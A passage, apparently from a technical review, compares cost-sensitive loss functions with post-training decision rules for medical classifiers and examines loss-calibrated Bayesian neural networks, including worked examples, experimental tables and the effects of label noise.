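One way to keep the slope from shrinking is to apply the costs to the raw score, z. The weighted hinge loss is c_FN × max(0, 1 − z) for an ill patient and c_FP × max(0, 1 + z) for a healthy one. With a risk of 0.1 and costs of 19 and 1, the average loss is 2.8 − z for scores between −1 and 1, so the best score is 1. The model again learns a decision, but the slope stays constant until the score is correct by a margin of 1. For a linear model, the loss is also convex.

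*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) studies a generalisation of this loss to any cost matrix. The generalised loss assigns each decision a point in the space of scores, sets the loss at that point to the decision's costs, and connects the points with flat surfaces. The paper proves that, with enough data, minimising this piecewise-linear loss leads to the best decisions if the model can represent the best boundary between them. A linear model trained with cross-entropy can miss this boundary at every threshold, as in the earlier example of two overlapping clouds of points, and weighted cross-entropy can miss it too.

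They tested linear models on samples of 500 cases, repeated 100 times. The table shows the average cost of the decisions:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, threshold search | Weighted cross-entropy | Piecewise-linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, two classes | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.364 | 0.353 |
| German loans, two classes | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| Student grades, three classes | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
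| Diabetes, three classes | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.716 |

Both cost-sensitive losses beat threshold adjustment on the two-class problems. With three classes, the differences between the losses are smaller than their standard errors, and searching for thresholds made the decisions worse. Finocchiaro and colleagues suspect that a threshold search is difficult with more than two classes, but the rule of least expected cost works without one.

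They also left post-training adjustment out of a test in which the model could refer a loan application to a person at a cost of 0.5, because they thought it was unclear how to define a threshold search. The same rule covers this case. If p is the probability of default, lending costs 5p, refusing costs 1 − p and referral costs 0.5. The bank should therefore lend when p is below 10%, refuse when it is above 50% and refer the applications in between. Because the test omitted this adjustment, it doesn't show how the piecewise-linear loss compares with the standard way of applying a cost matrix. The advantage of the piecewise-linear loss shrank with a four-layer neural network.

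### Keeping the logarithm

Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, put the costs into the loss but keep the logarithm of cross-entropy, so confident mistakes still produce a strong correction. With two classes, their loss is ordinary weighted cross-entropy with weights equal to the two costs. With more classes, the loss for an example of class k is

loss = −w_k log p_k − Σ_j c_jk log(1 − p_j), summed over the wrong classes j

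The first term is weighted cross-entropy. The second adds a penalty for the probability given to each wrong class, and c_jk sets the size of that penalty.

Suppose a patient has a tumour and a network gives "tumour" a probability of 0.1. Ordinary cross-entropy is 2.3 no matter how the network divides the remaining 0.9. With the costs from the earlier X-ray example, calling a tumour healthy costs 100 and calling it pneumonia costs 20. If the network gives "healthy" 0.6 and "pneumonia" 0.3, the second term is 98.8. If it swaps those two probabilities, the term falls to 54.0.

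This loss can produce the correct predictions in that example, which class weights could not. For a group of patients, the average penalty on class j is the expected cost of predicting j, multiplied by −log(1 − p_j). The best predictions in the example were "healthy" for the first patient and "pneumonia" for the second, who had a 2% chance of a tumour. With w_k = 1 for every class, the outputs that minimise the loss are 0.78 for "healthy" in the first patient and 0.52 for "pneumonia" in the second, so both predictions are correct. With w_k = 100, the first term dominates and the second patient's output for "healthy" rises to 0.91, so that prediction is wrong. The result therefore depends on w_k, which is not derived from the error costs in the table.

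Ho and Wookey tested the loss on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. For the two-class test, they made 100 datasets in which one digit stood for a rare disease, with 630 positive images and 63,000 negative ones. A miss cost $2,000 and a false alarm $100.

| Method | Misses | False alarms | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, threshold 0.5 | 45.4 | 12.7 | $5.78 |
| Cross-entropy, threshold tuned for F1 | 31.7 | 20.3 | $4.11 |
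| Cross-entropy weighted by cost | 16.1 | 127.2 | $2.81 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall but leaves out costs. Ho and Wookey did not try the threshold that the costs imply, which is 100 / 2,100, or about 0.048. Their comparison shows that using the costs helps, but not that the costs need to be used during training.

The multiclass test made one confusion, such as reading a 1 as a 2, 20 times as costly as other mistakes, and was repeated for all 90 possible confusions. The control network again predicted the most likely digit regardless of cost. The loss reduced the average number of costly confusions from 6.67 to 2.57 and the total cost by 9%, while the error rate rose from 3.56% to 3.62%.

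Dvora, Haba and Singer (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications*, applied a loss of the same form to 3,662 photographs of the retina. The task is to grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. In their asymmetric cost matrix, overestimating the disease costs 4 for one grade and up to 10 for four grades, and underestimating it costs twice as much. The average costs for three network designs were:

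| Network | Cross-entropy | Logarithmic loss with costs | Linear loss with costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1.883 | 1.755 | 2.111 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.900 | 1.860 | 2.623 |
| VGG19 | 2.068 | 2.054 | 3.518 |

The linear loss is an older design whose penalty, like that of the expected-cost loss, grows in proportion to the probability of a wrong grade. Shrinking gradients could explain its poor results, although Dvora and colleagues did not test this. The logarithmic loss reduced the cost by between 0.7% and 7% compared with plain cross-entropy. On DenseNet121, a method that ignores the costs and spreads part of each label over neighbouring grades did slightly better still (1.742).

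The gains may be small partly because Dvora and colleagues set the weight on the correct class to the largest cost in the matrix. In the X-ray example, this corresponds to w_k = 100, which gives the wrong prediction. Yet the average cost rose by 14.7% when they removed this weight, so it seems necessary in training even though it distorts the ideal decisions. They too used the cost matrix only to score the cross-entropy networks, which still predicted the most likely grade.

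### Risk-Calibrated Learning

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, aim to reduce the number of cancers that a network calls benign. They first sort the classes into a benign and a malignant group. Their penalty matrix contains 1 for a correct prediction or a confusion within a group, 5 for calling a benign case malignant, and 20 for calling a malignant case benign. For each training image, they look up the penalty for the class that currently has the highest output and multiply the cross-entropy by it:

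loss = M(true class, predicted class) × (−log p(true class))

The penalty also multiplies the gradient, so a missed cancer changes the network 20 times as much as under plain cross-entropy, but in the same direction. If the network calls a melanoma a harmless mole, training lowers the output for every wrong class, including other cancers, in the same proportions as plain cross-entropy. Ho and Wookey's loss instead lowers the output most for the wrong classes with the highest error costs.

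The penalty also jumps when the predicted class changes. Suppose a melanoma has an output of 0.30 for "melanoma" and 0.31 for "mole". The loss is 20 × 1.204 = 24.1. If the two outputs are swapped, the loss falls to 1.17. With two classes and unlimited capacity, these jumps place the best output right next to 0.5 for any cancer risk between about 5% and 83%. It is just below 0.5 when the risk is under 17% and just above 0.5 when the risk is higher. The decisions are reasonable for these penalties, but a doctor can learn almost nothing about the risk from the outputs.

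Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested the method on brain scans, skin photographs, and microscope images of breast and prostate tissue. They used two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. Their main baseline was focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ to concentrate training on difficult examples. The table gives the share of malignant cases that each network classified as benign, with accuracy over all classes in brackets. For the brain scans, "malignant" means any tumour.

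| Images | Network | Focal loss | Risk-Calibrated Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | ResNet-50 | 0.00% (99.5%) | 0.00% (99.3%) |
| Brain | ViT-B16 | 0.20% (99.0%) | 0.10% (98.6%) |
| Breast | ResNet-50 | 2.95% (53.8%) | 2.36% (56.0%) |
| Breast | ViT-B16 | 0.89% (54.8%) | 0.59% (47.8%) |
| Prostate | ResNet-50 | 9.07% (63.6%) | 6.23% (69.3%) |
| Prostate | ViT-B16 | 10.69% (71.1%) | 0.81% (57.8%) |
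| Skin | ResNet-50 | 39.41% (80.9%) | 18.24% (76.1%) |
| Skin | ViT-B16 | 43.32% (76.3%) | 24.10% (69.0%) |

On the skin photographs, ResNet-50 missed 56 cancers instead of 121, while false alarms rose from 176 to 252. With a penalty of 20 for each missed cancer and 5 for each false alarm, the total penalty fell by 28%. Plain cross-entropy missed 39.09% of the skin cancers, and label smoothing, which discourages extreme outputs, missed 38.44%. Weighted cross-entropy, with weights based on class frequencies rather than the penalties, missed 25.73%.

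None of these baselines applied a cost-based decision rule to a network trained without costs. With the same penalties, such a rule would flag a lesion when the combined probability of the malignant classes exceeds about 17%. It would have missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than choosing the most likely class. The experiments therefore do not show that the new loss is better than adjusting the decisions of an ordinary network. Changing the penalties to 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss reduced the share of missed skin cancers to 3.58% but led to many more mistakes on other classes.

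### Rewards and thresholds on skin images

Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues had already made such a comparison on skin photographs from the same public collection (*A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, 2023). They trained a network to estimate the probabilities of seven diagnoses. They then trained a second, smaller network using a table of rewards and penalties written by dermatologists. This network estimates the reward of each possible action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. As an alternative, they applied thresholds from the same dermatologists to the first network's probabilities.

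| Task | Measure | No costs | Thresholds | Reward table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or dismiss | Malignant lesions removed | 78.2% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Local treatment also possible | Malignant lesions mismanaged | 21.8% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| Monitoring of high-risk patients | Melanomas removed | 9.1% | 25.5% | 61.8% |

Thresholds did about as well as the reward table on the first task and better on the second, though these figures leave out unnecessary treatment of benign lesions. The thresholds may also have been stricter than the dermatologists intended, because the class-frequency weights in the first network's training loss inflate the probabilities of rare cancers.

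The reward table had a clear advantage in the third task, which covered 55 melanomas in 524 patients with many moles. Lowering the threshold raised the share of melanomas removed to 49.1%, but 98 patients had more than three benign lesions removed, compared with 23 under the reward-trained network. Some of this gain may come from extra information, because the reward-trained network compared each lesion with the average of the patient's other lesions, while the thresholds applied to each lesion separately.

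### Costs that differ from example to example

In their May 2026 study, Kang and Mussmann also tested methods that sample examples by cost or predict the cost directly. They describe each example by a cost margin Δ, the benefit of answering "yes" minus the benefit of answering "no". The sign of Δ gives the correct label, and its size is the cost of a mistake. For high blood pressure, Δ is the patient's reading minus 130. For toxic comments, it is log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)), so the cost of a mistake is 2.40 when ten raters agree and 0.34 when they split six to four.

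Regression on the cost margin trains a model to predict Δ with squared error, and the decision is "yes" if the prediction is positive. Squared error moves the prediction toward the average Δ of similar examples, which is the quantity needed to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. Suppose two of three similar patients have a reading of 128 and the third has 160. The most common label is "no", but the average Δ is (−2 − 2 + 30) / 3 = 8.7, so "yes" has the lower expected cost.

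Each cost in the table is again a fraction of the highest possible cost. Sampling here means keeping each training example with a probability proportional to its cost, training several models this way, and combining them.

| Task | Plain cross-entropy | Sampling by cost | Regression on Δ | Best cost-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.76% | 2.34% | 1.91% | 1.77% (threshold) |
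| High blood pressure | 14.83% | 14.48% | 14.58% | 14.46% (weighting) |
| Injured turkeys | 4.16% | not tested | 3.62% | 3.55% (weighting) |
| Wild or cultivated plants | 10.39% | not tested | 10.56% | 10.19% (calibrated weighting) |
| Artificial data | 0.50% | 0.78% | 0.26% | 0.26% (regression) |

Plain training won on the toxic comments by 0.01 percentage points. Cost-based methods won on the other three real tasks by 0.20 to 0.61 points, which is within the margin of error. Regression won clearly only on the artificial data, where the inputs almost fully determine the costs, and it halved the cost there. Improving the network helped more than any of these methods. On the turkey photographs, training all the layers instead of just the last reduced the cost from 4.16% to 2.27% with plain cross-entropy.

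With γ = 2 or more, focal loss had a cost between 82% and 97% on the real tasks, far worse than guessing. Kang and Mussmann attribute this to the low weight it gives clear-cut examples, which are the costly ones in their data. This failure does not happen everywhere. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates used the same γ on skin images and missed about as many cancers as with plain cross-entropy.

The methods also differ in how much work a change of costs creates:

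| Training method | Costs used in training | Is the output a probability? | What must change with the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | None | Yes, if calibrated | Only the decision rule |
| Weighted cross-entropy | One weight per class | Only after correction for the weights | The decision rule if the correction works, otherwise the model |
| Expected-cost or piecewise-linear loss | Full cost matrix | No, it represents a decision | The model |
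| Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy | Full cost matrix and a weight for each correct class | No | The model |
| Risk-Calibrated Learning | A penalty for each pair of true and predicted class | No | The model |
| Regression on the cost margin | A cost margin for each example | No, it estimates a difference in cost | The model |
| Reward-table training | A reward for each action and diagnosis | No, it estimates a reward | The second, smaller network |

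## How loss-calibrated Bayesian networks build utility into training

Training with a cost-sensitive loss usually produces a single set of network parameters. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over its parameters, because many settings usually fit the training data. In *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018) added the utility function to the training of such a network. "Loss-calibrated" here means that the utility influences the fitted distribution. Caplin and colleagues use the term differently.

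### A distribution over network parameters

Let θ stand for all the parameters of a network and D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over θ in the light of the data:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

The prior, P(θ), describes which settings are plausible before training. The likelihood, P(D | θ), is the product of the probabilities that a network with parameters θ gives to the recorded labels, so its negative logarithm is the total cross-entropy. To predict class c for a patient with input x, the network averages its outputs over the posterior:

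P(c | x, D) = ∫ P(c | x, θ) P(θ | D) dθ

Suppose two settings of the network's weights are equally plausible, and one gives a patient a risk of 2% while the other gives 18%. The average is 10%, so a hospital that treats patients whose risk is above 5% should treat this one.

P(D) is an integral over every possible setting of perhaps millions of parameters, so nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution Q(θ), such as a Gaussian, and adjusts Q to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

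KL(Q || P) = ∫ Q(θ) log [Q(θ) / P(θ | D)] dθ

The divergence is zero only if Q equals the posterior. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the average log-likelihood under Q minus the divergence of Q from the prior. Unlike the posterior, the ELBO can be computed without P(D).

Monte Carlo dropout is a way to do this that takes little computation. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) interprets dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, as a variational approximation in which Q gives each parameter either its trained value or zero. Under this interpretation, ordinary training with dropout and L2 regularisation maximises the ELBO. To make a prediction, the engineer leaves dropout on, runs the network several times and averages the outputs. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth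 for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same procedure.

Dropout approximates the posterior crudely. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, fitted a model with ten parameters, for which dropout can produce only 2^10 = 1,024 functions. None of them was the true function, so the approximate posterior gave it a probability of zero. The user also sets the dropout rate by hand, although this rate largely determines how uncertain the network appears.

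### Why an approximate posterior may need the utility

With the exact posterior, a hospital can calculate each patient's class probabilities and then choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If the costs change, the posterior stays the same and the hospital only has to choose the action again. In *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (2011), Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani argued that inference and decision can't be separated this way when the posterior is approximate, because an approximation always contains errors and some of them affect the decision more than others.

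They use the example of a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. Suppose the posterior has two peaks, with a 90% chance that the temperature is normal and a 10% chance that it is above the critical point. Running the plant has a loss of 19 above the critical point and 0 at a normal temperature, while shutting it down has a loss of 1 at any temperature. The expected loss from running it is 1.9, so the operator should shut it down.

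Now suppose the operator approximates this posterior with a single Gaussian. KL(Q || P) is large if Q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, such as between the peaks, so the best Gaussian tends to sit on the larger peak. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes* (Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao, 2019) also gives this tendency as a reason for poor decisions. If the Gaussian puts only 0.1% probability above the critical point, the expected loss from running the plant seems to be 0.019, and the operator keeps it running.

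Lacoste-Julien and colleagues measure an approximation's error by the extra expected cost of its decision under the exact posterior, which here is 1.9 − 1 = 0.9. Any Gaussian that puts more than 1/19, or 5.3%, of its probability above the critical point has no extra cost, however badly it fits elsewhere. Computing this measure requires the exact posterior, so they optimise a substitute.

### Deriving the training objective

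Cobb and colleagues derived a similar objective for neural networks. Let h be a possible decision, such as a diagnosis. For fixed parameters, its expected utility is the conditional gain:

G(h | x, θ) = Σ_c u(h, c) P(c | x, θ)

For a whole training set, with a decision h_i for each patient i, they multiply the gains and average the product over the posterior:

G(H) = ∫ G(H | θ) P(θ | D) dθ, where G(H | θ) = Π_i G(h_i | x_i, θ)

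The aim is to make G(H) large. Multiplying and dividing by Q turns its logarithm into the logarithm of an average over Q:

log G(H) = log ∫ Q(θ) × [P(θ | D) G(H | θ) / Q(θ)] dθ

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 4, the two are 0.92 and 0.69. Applied here, it gives

log G(H) ≥ −KL(Q || P) + ∫ Q(θ) log G(H | θ) dθ

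The right-hand side is a lower bound that training can raise. The gap between the two sides is KL(Q || P̃), where

P̃(θ) = P(θ | D) × G(H | θ) / G(H)

With the decisions fixed, raising the bound therefore fits Q to P̃ instead of the ordinary posterior. P̃ is the posterior weighted by the utility, so it gives extra probability to parameter settings under which the chosen decisions have a high expected utility. Morais and Pillow (2022) call it the "utility-weighted posterior" in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*.

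The first part of the bound, −KL(Q || P), differs from the ELBO only by a constant. Changing the signs and drawing one dropout mask (a random choice of units to switch off) for each patient gives a loss that standard software can minimise:

loss = −Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, θ_i) + L2 penalty − Σ_i log Σ_c u(h_i, c) P(c | x_i, θ_i)

Here y_i is the recorded class and θ_i are the parameters left after applying the mask. The terms before the last sum are the ordinary loss of a dropout network.

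### The training loop

The loss depends on the decisions, and the best decisions depend on the network. Cobb and colleagues alternate between the two:

1. Draw a batch of patients and run the network several times on each, with a different dropout mask every time.
2. For each patient, average the utility of every possible decision over these runs and choose the decision h with the highest average.
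3. Run the network again with a new mask and compute the loss, treating h as fixed.
4. Take one gradient step on the parameters and return to step 1.

After training, the network makes decisions for new patients as in steps 1 and 2. The method therefore uses the utility function twice, to fit the network and to choose the final decision.

### An example with three diagnoses

Cobb and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that diagnoses diabetes. They assign a cost to each mistake, from £30 for calling a moderate case severe to £100 for calling a severe case healthy, and convert the costs to utilities with the formula 2 − cost / £50:

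| Diagnosis | Patient is healthy | Patient has moderate diabetes | Patient has severe diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Moderate | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Severe | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Suppose that two runs of the network on the same patient give these probabilities and expected utilities:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (healthy, moderate, severe) | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
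| Utility of "healthy" | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Utility of "moderate" | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| Utility of "severe" | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.37 |

The decision h is "moderate", although "healthy" is the most likely class. If the new mask in step 3 also gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the utility term in the loss is −log 1.46 = −0.38.

To see how this term changes the network, take the softmax scores f_k from which it computes its probabilities. The downhill direction of the utility term for score k is

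P_k × (u(h, k) − G) / G

where P_k is the probability of class k and G is the gain, here 1.46. For cross-entropy, the downhill direction is 1 − P_k for the recorded class and −P_k for the others. The table gives both, with positive numbers for scores that training raises:

| Score | Cross-entropy, patient recorded as healthy | Cross-entropy, patient recorded as severe | Utility term, either label |
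|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.089 |
| Moderate | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.111 |
| Severe | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.022 |

### Reinforcing the network's own decision

The last column is the same for both labels because the utility term contains h and the network's own probabilities, but not the recorded label y. The label enters the loss only through the ordinary likelihood, whereas an expected-cost loss uses it to look up the cost. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues even compute their version of the utility term on test cases, whose labels are unknown.

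Because the term uses the current decision, it pushes the network towards classes for which that decision is good. In the example, it raises the probability of "moderate" and lowers that of "severe", even if the patient's diabetes is recorded as severe. Cross-entropy is much stronger here, so the probability of "severe" still rises overall. But the two terms can be equally strong, and the results then differ from what the cost matrix implies.

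In a two-class problem where a missed case costs 19 and a false alarm costs 1, each utility can be set to 19 minus the cost. If the current decision is not to treat, the gain is 19 × (1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of this gain is log(1 − p), which is what one more healthy patient would add to the log-likelihood. The network therefore trains as if each untreated patient came with an additional healthy one. With unlimited data and capacity, the best output for an untreated group with true risk q is q / 2 instead of q.

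For a group with a true risk of 8%, the output is then 4%. This is below the threshold of 5%, so the decision remains not to treat, at an expected cost of 1.52 instead of 0.92. If training had started from the decision to treat, the output would have settled at 8.4% and the decision would have been correct. Both outcomes are stable at any true risk between about 5% and 10%, so the decision can depend on where training starts. A network that learns an average risk of 2% before it learns to tell patients apart would start from the decision not to treat, which is wrong for patients in this range.

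More data do not remove this effect, because the loss contains one utility term for each training patient. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues average the costs over patients before taking a single logarithm, so the influence of the utility fades as the likelihood grows. *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes* (2019) proves that, with a utility term of this fixed size, the decisions approach the best ones as data accumulate. It proves the same for ordinary variational inference, so loss calibration can have an advantage in that setting only when data are limited.

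In the power plant example, the tilt also fails to draw the approximation towards the danger it missed, whichever decision the operator makes. If the operator keeps the plant running, the utility above the critical temperature is zero, so the tilted posterior gives no probability to the dangerous region. If the operator shuts it down, the utility is the same at every temperature, so the tilted posterior equals the ordinary one. Morais and Pillow tested a version in which failing to shut down an overheated plant is still the worst mistake, but a shutdown is penalised only if the temperature is normal. The loss-calibrated variational fit still led to the decision to keep the plant running. Their own variant, which matches the mean and variance of the tilted posterior, led to a shutdown.

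### Adding a constant to every utility

Adding the same number to every utility never changes the best decision, but it does change the training loss. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, trace this to the logarithm. In the formula for the downhill direction, a constant leaves the difference u(h, k) − G unchanged but increases the G in the denominator. For the diabetes patient, the effect is:

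| Constant added | Best diagnosis | Gain G | Push on the "moderate" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moderate | 1.46 | 0.111 |
| 10 | Moderate | 11.46 | 0.014 |
| 100 | Moderate | 101.46 | 0.0016 |

As the constant added to the utilities grows, the utility term loses influence and training approaches ordinary variational inference. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that the term has the most influence when the lowest possible utility is zero. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number then has no effect, because the logarithm turns the factor into an additive term that does not affect training.

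An engineer must choose a constant from which to subtract the costs, because a negative gain has no logarithm. Choosing it so that the lowest utility is zero, which seems natural, makes the strength of the whole utility term depend on the worst mistake in the table. Suppose that calling a severe case healthy costs £10,000 instead of £100, and that each utility is £10,000 minus the cost. The best diagnosis for this patient is still "moderate", but the push on its score falls from 0.111 to 0.0008, so the utility term has almost no effect for a patient whom the network already diagnoses as ill.

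Kuśmierczyk and colleagues recommend replacing the highest cost with, for example, the 90th percentile of the costs seen in training. They designed this replacement for costs without an upper limit, and it requires approximating the logarithm. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues treat the constant as a setting that moves the method between full loss calibration and ordinary inference. Adjusting the constant can also prevent the trap in the two-class example. With 100 added to every utility, a group with a true risk of 8% that starts out untreated would reach an output of 7.0%, so the network would switch to treating it. An engineer using the method should therefore choose the constant by comparing the cost of decisions on held-out patients.

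### Limited networks and limited approximations

Loss calibration addresses errors in approximating the posterior. Limited network capacity is a different problem. A network that is too small to represent the true risks can make poor decisions even if its posterior is exact. Le Folgoc and colleagues call the resulting error "model discrepancy" and separate it from uncertainty within the model. A large network can represent the true risks, but its posterior may have many peaks, which the usual Gaussian and dropout approximations cannot capture, according to *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025).

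The earlier example of three equal groups of patients, with risks of 2%, 10% and 60%, illustrates the second case. If a model can split them only once, the split that minimises cross-entropy leads to decisions with higher losses than another split would. With enough data, the exact posterior puts nearly all its probability on that split. This leaves almost no uncertainty to approximate, so the premise of Lacoste-Julien and colleagues does not justify involving the utility.

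Adding the utility term does not help in this example, because the loss is lower for the worse split. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the lowest possible loss per patient is about 0.41 for the worse split and 0.49 for the better one. In other cases, the term could change which errors a small network makes, and Cobb and colleagues propose their method for networks with limited capacity. But their derivation does not show that the change would be an improvement. Averaging over the posterior does not repair a misspecified model either. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that Bayesian learning improves calibration only if the model is well specified.

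### What the tilted posterior means

An ordinary posterior describes what someone with a given prior and model should believe after seeing the data. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) calls this a belief posterior and contrasts it with a decision posterior, a distribution chosen because it performs well on a stated loss. Their formulas can look the same, since each multiplies a starting distribution by a factor that depends on the data.

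McAlinn and Takanashi prove that a distribution built from a loss is a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and terms that do not involve the parameters. They test this by summing the data-dependent factor over all possible data, which for a likelihood gives the same total for every parameter setting.

The tilted posterior fails this test. With the decision fixed, its factor for one patient is P(y | x, θ) × G(h | x, θ). Summing over the possible labels y gives G(h | x, θ), because the probabilities add up to 1. In the diabetes example, with "moderate" as the decision, this sum is 1.37 for run 1's parameters and 1.55 for run 2's. The sums would be equal for all parameters only if "moderate" had the same expected utility under all of them.

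The probabilities from a loss-calibrated network therefore reflect the costs of errors as well as the evidence about the patient. Suppose the two runs are the only possible parameter settings and the ordinary posterior gives each a probability of 50%. The tilt changes these to 46.9% and 53.1%, which raises the probability of severe diabetes from 20% to 20.6% without any new evidence about the patient. A doctor who wants to know the risk needs the untilted figure, and a hospital that revises its costs has to refit the network.

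Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, defines an approximate posterior as adequate if the expected loss of the action it leads to exceeds that of the best action by no more than a chosen amount, with both losses calculated under the exact posterior. If a patient's exact risk is 10% and the treatment threshold is 5%, approximations that give 6% and 30% both lead to treatment, so both are adequate even if no extra loss is allowed.

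Plummer also shows that an approximation with a closer overall fit can lead to a worse decision. The exact posterior in the example covers four quantities in two correlated pairs, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.35. One approximation keeps only the stronger correlation and has a KL divergence of 0.074. Another keeps only the weaker one and has a KL divergence of 0.624. For a decision that depends on the weakly correlated pair, the better-fitting approximation has an extra loss of 0.1225 and the other has none.

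This supports the premise that an approximation should suit its purpose, but not the particular objective that Cobb and colleagues optimise. A fit to the tilted posterior may still lead to the wrong action, as it did for the power plant. Nobody can calculate Plummer's extra cost for a real network, because it requires the exact posterior, and it would also leave out any error in the model itself. The average cost of decisions on held-out patients includes both approximation error and model error, provided the patients' recorded labels are correct.

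## Label noise and the tests of loss-calibrated networks

Recorded labels are often wrong. A radiologist may mistake a shadow for pneumonia, or a clerk may enter the wrong diagnosis. A class weight multiplies an example's loss even when its label is wrong, so label noise is a natural test for methods that build error costs into training. Cobb and colleagues argue that noise makes weighted cross-entropy a poor choice and that their loss-calibrated networks handle it better.

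### How a weight multiplies a wrong label

Suppose a hospital records 5% of its healthy patients as ill, and makes no mistakes with the ill ones. Among patients whose X-rays show nothing wrong, the share recorded as ill is 0.05. With a weight of 19 on the ill class, the best output for these patients is

19 × 0.05 / (19 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.5

A network without weights gives patients with no risk an output of 0.05, which is exactly the decision threshold for a cost ratio of 19 to 1. Both systems therefore fail in the same way. They score treating and not treating these patients equally, and they recommend treatment for anyone with a slightly higher risk.

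More generally, let α be the share of healthy patients recorded as ill and β the share of ill patients recorded as healthy. A patient with a true risk of q then has a recorded risk of

(1 − β)q + α(1 − q)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0, a true risk of 0.05 becomes a recorded risk of 0.0975. A hospital that knows α should raise its threshold from 0.05 to 0.0975, or lower the weight from 19 to 9.3. The opposite mistake matters much less at this cost ratio. If the hospital instead records 5% of its ill patients as healthy, the right threshold falls only to 0.0475.

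Any extra harm from weighting must come from fitting a finite amount of data. For example, a hospital might wrongly record one of 20 healthy patients with similar X-rays as ill. If the network gives all 20 the same output, the lowest possible total loss is 4.0 without weights and 26.3 with a weight of 19 on the ill label. The network can bring either loss close to zero by using an irrelevant detail of the mislabelled patient's image to memorise the label. Memorising therefore reduces the loss by 6.6 times as much with the weight, or 3.5 times as much if the engineer rescales the weights to average 1 in this group.

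An L2 penalty that stops the unweighted network from memorising a wrong positive label may be too weak to stop the weighted one. If the weighted network memorises the label through an irrelevant detail about the patient, new patients who share that detail would get false alarms. Heavy weights also reduce the effective sample size, which adds further noise.

Cobb and colleagues make a related argument from probability theory. Cross-entropy is a negative log-likelihood, so it encodes the model's assumptions about label noise. Giving a record a weight of 19 is equivalent to observing the same label 19 times independently, which makes a recording error seem very unlikely. They conclude that costs belong in a separate utility function. This is a good reason not to weight the likelihood, but it does not show that training needs a utility term, because post-training adjustment also leaves the likelihood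 unweighted.

*LiLAW* (2025) describes a method that limits the influence of mislabelled data by adjusting each example's weight during training. In a test on images from 100 classes with 50% label noise, it raised accuracy by 1.35 percentage points with cross-entropy and by 1.15 points with focal loss. Without noise, it lowered accuracy by 0.01 and 0.18 points, respectively. The weights do not account for unequal error costs.

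### Wrong diagnoses in simulated patients

Cobb and colleagues first tested loss calibration on their diabetes example. They simulated three blood-test values for each of 150 training patients and gave some patients the wrong diagnosis. They then trained three networks, each with one hidden layer of 20 units. The first used ordinary cross-entropy, and the second used the loss-calibrated objective. The third used weighted cross-entropy, with a weight of 1 for healthy patients and 2 for patients with moderate or severe diabetes. They chose these weights by trial and error.

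All three networks made their final diagnoses by the same rule, choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility. The loss-calibrated network achieved the highest utility on the test patients, followed by the standard network and then the weighted one. The weighted network too often diagnosed healthy patients with moderate diabetes. Cobb and colleagues attribute these errors to the weights, which they say make the network overfit to wrong labels.

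Counting the costs twice, once in the class weights and again in the utility table, would produce the same mistake. In the table, calling a moderate case healthy costs £50 and the reverse costs £40, so for a patient who is one or the other, "moderate" is the better diagnosis when its probability is above 0.44. But a weight of 2 on moderate cases turns a true probability of 0.29 into an output of 0.44, so the weighted network would switch to "moderate" at 0.29, even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. Dividing the network's outputs by the class weights before applying the utility table would have removed this effect. Without that step, the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from label noise.

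### Handwritten digits with random labels

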